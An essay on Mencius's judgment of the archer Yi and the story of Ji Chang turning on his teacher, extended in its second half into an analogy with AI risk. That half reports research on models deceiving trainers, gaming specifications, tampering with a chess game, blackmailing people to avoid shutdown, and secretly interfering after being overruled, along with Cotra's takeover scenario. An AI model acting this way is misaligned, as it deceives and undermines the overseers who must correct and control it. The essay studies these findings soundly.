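Mencius comments that Yi was also to blame. In James Legge's translation, on Chinese Notes' *Mencius 孟子* page, Mencius then quotes Gongming Yi as saying that Yi seemed blameless, and explains that this meant only that his blame was slight. Many readers take Gongming Yi to be a disciple arguing with Mencius face to face. Brooks (2013), in *Gungming Yi*, gives a good reason to think he is being quoted, because in the three other passages of the *Mencius* where he appears, he can be read as an older authority whom Mencius cites. Brooks thinks that an unnamed speaker quotes him here and Mencius explains the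 remark away. On that reading, Mencius was trying to overturn an established opinion that Yi had done nothing wrong.

Mencius argues by telling another story. The state of Zheng sends Zizhuo Ruzi to raid Wei, and Wei sends an archer after him. Zizhuo Ruzi is too ill that day to hold his bow, and says he is a dead man. When his driver tells him the pursuer is Yugong Zhisi, he says he will live. The driver is baffled, since Yugong Zhisi is one of the best shots in Wei. Zizhuo Ruzi explains that Yugong Zhisi learned from Yingong Zhita, who had learned from him. He reasons that Yingong Zhita is an upright man, so he must have chosen upright friends.

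Yugong Zhisi arrives and asks why the master isn't holding his bow. When he hears the reason, he says he can't bear to use the master's own art to harm him, but doesn't dare neglect his ruler's business. He knocks the heads off his arrows against a chariot wheel, shoots four of them and goes home.

Ji Chang is in almost the same position as Yugong Zhisi when he has one arrow left and his teacher can't shoot back. But Ji Chang shoots to kill, whereas Yugong Zhisi makes his arrows harmless.

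The story supports the case against Yi less than it seems to. It shows that a teacher with a good pupil may be safe, but not that a teacher with a bad one has done something wrong. Yi would be at fault only if he could have told what Pang Meng was like, and Mencius doesn't say what Yi knew. The objection attributed to Gongming Yi is reasonable, because a murderer is responsible for his crime and his victim may have been unlucky. Mencius partly concedes this by calling Yi's share of the blame slight.

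He can fairly claim that someone who teaches a deadly skill has a duty to consider who is learning it. A teacher who never considers this is careless, even if careful thought might not have saved him. Fei Wei does badly by this standard, because he checks whether Ji Chang blinks and how well he sees but never asks him why he wants to learn.

It is less clear whether the teacher's duty is to choose good pupils or to make them good. Selby suggests that Yi's fault was to teach technique without humility. Guo, who thinks Nakajima used this passage in creating his Fei Wei, similarly supposes that a teacher who had raised an upright pupil would not have been attacked. But Zizhuo Ruzi reasons about choosing friends and doesn't mention how he trained anyone.

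The history of Yi in the *Zuo zhuan*, an early chronicle attached to the annals of the state of Lu, fits the charge of choosing badly. In Selby's translation of the entry for the fourth year of Duke Xiang, this Yi is a usurping ruler who ignores his virtuous officials and trusts a man whose previous lord had dismissed him. Yi's own retainers kill him on his way back from a hunt. The twelfth-century scholar Zhu Xi identified Pang Meng as the leader of that ambush, although the passage doesn't mention him.

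### Another version of the chase

The *Zuo zhuan* also has a different version of Mencius's counterexample, under the fourteenth year of Duke Xiang (559 BC). Ministers in Wei have expelled their duke, and Gongsun Ding is driving the duke's chariot. Yu Gongchai, who learned archery from Gongsun Ding, chases them with his own pupil, Yin Gongtuo. The pursuers' names are close to those of the two younger archers in the *Mencius*, but teacher and pupil have swapped places.

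Yu Gongchai says that shooting would betray his teacher and that not shooting would mean execution. He shoots at the yoke of the chariot and turns back. Yin Gongtuo then says that Yu Gongchai was acting for his own teacher, but that he himself is further removed, and he turns round to resume the chase. Gongsun Ding hands the reins to the duke and shoots Yin Gongtuo through the arm.

In the *Mencius*, choosing a good pupil protects a teacher even from that pupil's own pupil, whom the teacher didn't choose. In the *Zuo zhuan*, loyalty lasts for one generation and then fails, and Gongsun Ding survives because he is well enough to shoot. We can't tell which version is closer to what happened, if either is. But Mencius's argument depends on good character passing reliably from one archer to the next, and the *Zuo zhuan* gives a plausible reason why it might not.

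### What a teacher can do

Choosing pupils by character is hard because the most revealing moment comes only after they have been taught. The charioteer Zaofu's three years of humble service look like a test of character, and he never turns on his teacher. But Ji Chang, who spent two years under a loom and three years looking at a louse, would surely have passed the same test. A pupil whose goal is rank has good reason to behave well while he still needs lessons, so his good behaviour doesn't distinguish him from an upright pupil.

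Mencius might not have wanted teachers to be too selective. In the Chinese Notes translation, he says elsewhere in the same part of the book that people of virtue and ability should train those who lack them. If they turn the others away, he adds, hardly an inch separates the good from the bad.

A teacher who holds something back doesn't need to judge his pupil's character. What he withholds can protect him from an attack or give the pupil a reason not to attack. Gan Ying's method of catching arrows saves him after Fei Wei has shot, but seems to do nothing to discourage the shot. The singer Qin Qing does better by letting his pupil Xue Tan hear what he hasn't yet learned, which keeps Xue Tan with him for life. In the earlier example, an equal with *p* = 0.5 would stay peaceful if he thought the remaining lessons were worth more than 0.2. But if every teacher dies without passing on everything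 he knows, each generation learns less than the one before.

In Nakajima's version, Fei Wei gives his pupil more to learn by sending him to Gan Ying. Guo contrasts Fei Wei with Zizhuo Ruzi, because Fei Wei is protecting himself and has done nothing to make Ji Chang more upright. Sending Ji Chang away also passes the danger to Gan Ying, who is now the archer above him, and it works only while there is a better teacher elsewhere.

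Fei Wei makes his pupil a son only after surviving the attack. The adoption takes further an idea in Mencius, who puts a teacher "in the place of a father or elder brother". But Mencius also says that friends should urge each other to be good, and that when fathers and sons do this, it badly damages the affection between them. If he is right, the adoption makes it harder for Fei Wei to correct his pupil's character.

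In Shen Yiguan's Ming dynasty *Biography of the Boxer Zhang Songxi*, Zhang uses several of these precautions together. He is a quiet tailor who hides from visitors. When an official summons him to train soldiers, he refuses because he swore a strict oath to his teacher not to teach the wrong people. This oath is much narrower than Fei Wei and Ji Chang's, since it still allows him to teach suitable people. Zhang takes only one or two pupils, doesn't teach them all his methods, and dies at home. His caution may not have been what kept him safe, since Shen also describes Bian Cheng, a famous boxer who taught freely, and doesn't mention any pupil attacking Bian.

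## Reading the story as a warning about trained AI systems

Fei Wei trains a pupil until the pupil is able to kill him, and some researchers worry that AI developers could similarly train systems that are able to kill them. Nobody seems to have published this reading of Ji Chang's story in English or Chinese, so it is only a proposal. Nothing in the *Liezi* supports it. The story just before this one features an automaton, but the automaton never turns on its maker, and the two stories are probably placed together because both are about astonishing skill.

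### Alex and Magma

The nearest counterpart in AI research is a scenario from 2022, when AI models were much weaker. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma uses reinforcement learning, which means scoring what a model does and adjusting the model to score higher. Human judges give many of these scores, or "rewards".

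Fei Wei never asked about his pupil's motives. Magma at least gives Alex low rewards for any bad behaviour its staff notice, but it can only reward behaviour, and Cotra argues that Alex could behave exactly the same way during training with any of a wide range of goals.

While people control the rewards, Alex does best by seeming safe and helpful, and by deceiving its judges when a lie would score better than the truth. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Ji Chang's five obedient years might have looked much the same to Fei Wei, but the narrator never suggests that Ji Chang was pretending. He may not have thought of killing anyone until he considered who could match him. That would be harder to guard against than Alex's deception, because nobody can discover a plan the pupil hasn't made yet.

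Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work. Their research makes them more numerous and more capable, and people understand less and less of what they are doing. Cotra expects the copies to try to take over once their odds of success are good enough that they expect more reward from trying than from continuing to cooperate. The pupil in the earlier archery example makes the same kind of comparison, and neither he nor Alex needs a new goal to change from obedience to attack.

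Their reasons for attacking are less alike. Ji Chang apparently wants to be the best archer, but Alex doesn't need to be better than anyone. It attacks because people can still lower its rewards or retrain it, which would interfere with almost any goal it might have. Fei Wei has no such power over Ji Chang once the lessons are over.

Cotra was describing what she thought would happen without serious precautions, and she didn't expect events to follow her story closely. She assumed that Magma would race to build the most powerful model it could and take only the obvious safety measures. Even under those assumptions, she wasn't confident of her conclusion. Some people had suggested that training might naturally favour honest models, for instance because honesty is a simple strategy. She doubted this because an honest Alex would sometimes earn less reward than a dishonest one, though in 2022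 her argument was about a model nobody had built.

### Beating a stronger opponent

In 2025, Palisade Research told several AI models to beat a stronger chess engine, and some of them tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay it. Ji Chang had a similar choice between becoming a better archer and removing his rival. But his rival was also his teacher, while the chess engine had taught the models nothing. The researchers had also told the models to win, whereas nobody told Ji Chang to become the only great archer.

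A single game is also a narrow test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls the chess study a toy setting and adds eight others. The researchers look for "specification gaming", in which a model gets a high score by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one setting, the model sorts a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. One email, from a colleague, recommends replacing the model with a better email assistant. In a control version, the colleague recommends replacing the assistant in Slack, a workplace chat program. If the model hides the first email more often than the second, the researchers count the difference as gaming.

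Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The three settings with the highest average rates of gaming involved a faulty programming test, a multiple-choice quiz and a sales quota. The email setting wasn't among them, which suggests that the models had no special tendency to act against rivals.

The study supports Cotra's argument in another way. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. Gaming rates rose by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. Rewarding results seems to make models more likely to get them by unintended means. But none of the eight settings tests for a plan to seize control, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a more general way of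 reasoning that leads to them.

Simply telling a model not to use the particular trick reduced gaming in every model except one that already did little of it, and almost ended it in the sales setting. Fei Wei never tells Ji Chang not to kill him, though doing so probably would not have made much difference. The researchers knew which trick to forbid, but in ordinary use developers often won't have that knowledge.

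### A model facing replacement

Fei Wei never threatens Ji Chang, but in 2025 the AI company Anthropic studied a different motive by putting models from several companies into fictional situations where, for example, people planned to shut them down. The researchers were looking for "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful actions by an AI system that pursues something other than what its developers intended. Some models harmed people in these situations, including by blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of its later work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96% of the time. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the same test.

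This is a large improvement, but a perfect score can be misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same work, explains that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations. Ji Chang's test with the awl was better designed because it differed from his practice with the loom. Anthropic didn't train its later models on these scenarios, so their scores mean more, although their training text may include published accounts of the test.

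Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) note in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that some researchers also warned against dramatic interpretations, because the behaviour had appeared in constructed experiments and not in everyday use.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) raise similar doubts about their own newer tests of fourteen models. In one test, supervisors at an AI company have overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models in this test never did in 200 runs, though most sometimes interfered openly.

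The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one using a few of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts therefore don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use or which company's models are safest. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these numbers are too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

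### Where the motive comes from

Fei Wei could encourage or scold Ji Chang, but he couldn't decide what his pupil wanted. Developers have much more influence over what their models want. As part of training, Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values it wants its models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". If Mencius was right to blame Yi a little for teaching a bad man, developers presumably deserve more blame for a bad model, because they helped make it bad.

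Even so, a model can pick up bad habits early in its training. Developers first train it to predict text, using an enormous collection of human writing, and only then train it to be helpful and safe. Kutasov and colleagues think the model used blackmail largely because the later training had left gaps, in which it fell back on what it had learned from text, and not because that training had accidentally encouraged it. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools.

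In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that its other ideas of how an AI behaves came from science fiction. Anthropic mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

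Sornette and colleagues think the problem goes well beyond stories about robots. They argue that models learn from the whole record of how people treat one another, including threats and coercion, and that later training makes such behaviour less likely without removing it. The stories in the *Liezi* and the *Mencius* about pupils who turn on their teachers are a very small part of that record.

Both explanations resemble Nakajima's version of the story, in which Ji Chang's ambition comes before his training. The *Liezi* doesn't specify when his ambition began. The comparison is imperfect because developers choose the text a model learns from, while Fei Wei had no part in Ji Chang's earlier life. The explanations also differ from Cotra's, in which rewards teach Alex to deceive. The gaming experiments support her claim about rewards, but the blackmail research suggests that rewards are not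 the only cause of bad behavior.

### A pupil who keeps improving

The peace between the two archers depends partly on their equal skill. Alex, the AI in Cotra's scenario, overtakes its teachers and keeps improving, so a truce that made sense one year might not the next.

In the earlier example, a pupil with no lessons left attacks when *p*, his chance of winning, is greater than *b*, the value of shared first place (sole first place being worth 1). If the adoption raises *b* to 0.8, a pupil who is his master's equal (*p* = 0.5) does not attack, but one who goes on improving until *p* = 0.9 does. As *p* approaches 1, the only safe pupil is one whose *b* is at least 1, meaning that he likes sharing first place at least as much as having it to himself.

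This weakens most of the safeguards in the archery stories. If a teacher holds back one trick, as Gan Ying did, a pupil who keeps improving may discover it or find a way around it. The oath of secrecy would correspond to an agreement among developers to stop training more capable systems. The agreement would bind only those who joined, and Cotra expected competition to make stopping difficult, since everyone would feel pressure to build such systems first.

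Choosing a pupil by his conduct would work no better with Alex than with Ji Chang. Punishing a failed attack could make matters worse. Cotra thinks Magma would respond by giving Alex a very low reward, and that this would probably teach Alex to wait until it was more certain of success.

### Raising a model

Mencius's concern with the pupil's character applies better to AI, because a pupil who doesn't want to attack is safe however strong he becomes. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) come closest to this concern in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, where they propose teaching models values from the start of training. They object that developers now build a model's abilities first and try to give it good values afterwards. Fei Wei worked in the same order, training Ji Chang to be a deadly archer before taking him as a son.

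Under the proposal, developers would rewrite a model's training text so that it reads like one person's experiences. The model would learn *Moby-Dick* from a narrator who mentions that he is reading it, instead of from the bare text. A kind grandfather might talk about caring for the land while he explains forestry. Simple ideas about honesty would come early, and difficult ethical dilemmas much later. Aydin and colleagues hope this would make a model's skills and values very hard to separate.

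This is closer to the later view that Yi should have made his pupil good than to Mencius's own example, which is about choosing well.

The proposal also depends on good character passing from teacher to pupil. People couldn't rewrite so much text, so an existing model would do it. Aydin and colleagues consider the values of existing models superficial, but think such a model would still teach well as long as nobody was trying to corrupt it. Loyalty didn't pass down reliably among the archers of the *Zuo zhuan*. The risk with a teacher model is different, because it could write an unnoticed flaw into everything the student learns from.

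Aydin and colleagues also admit that somebody would have to decide which values to teach, and that companies might not want a model that is hard to adapt to new purposes. They accept that raising a model this way might not be enough by itself, and suggest using it alongside the later training they criticise.

They report no experiments. The nearest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and saw its blackmail rate fall from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the model had already learned from ordinary text before this training, so the experiment couldn't test whether starting earlier would work better.

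Other results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that late training can achieve more than Aydin and colleagues expect. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations like those in three of their tests. Average misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its values and reasons, the average fell to about 3%.

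A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well, even though it looked nothing like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was still 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 could not have overpowered its developers, so these experiments don't show how a model with the same training would behave once it could.
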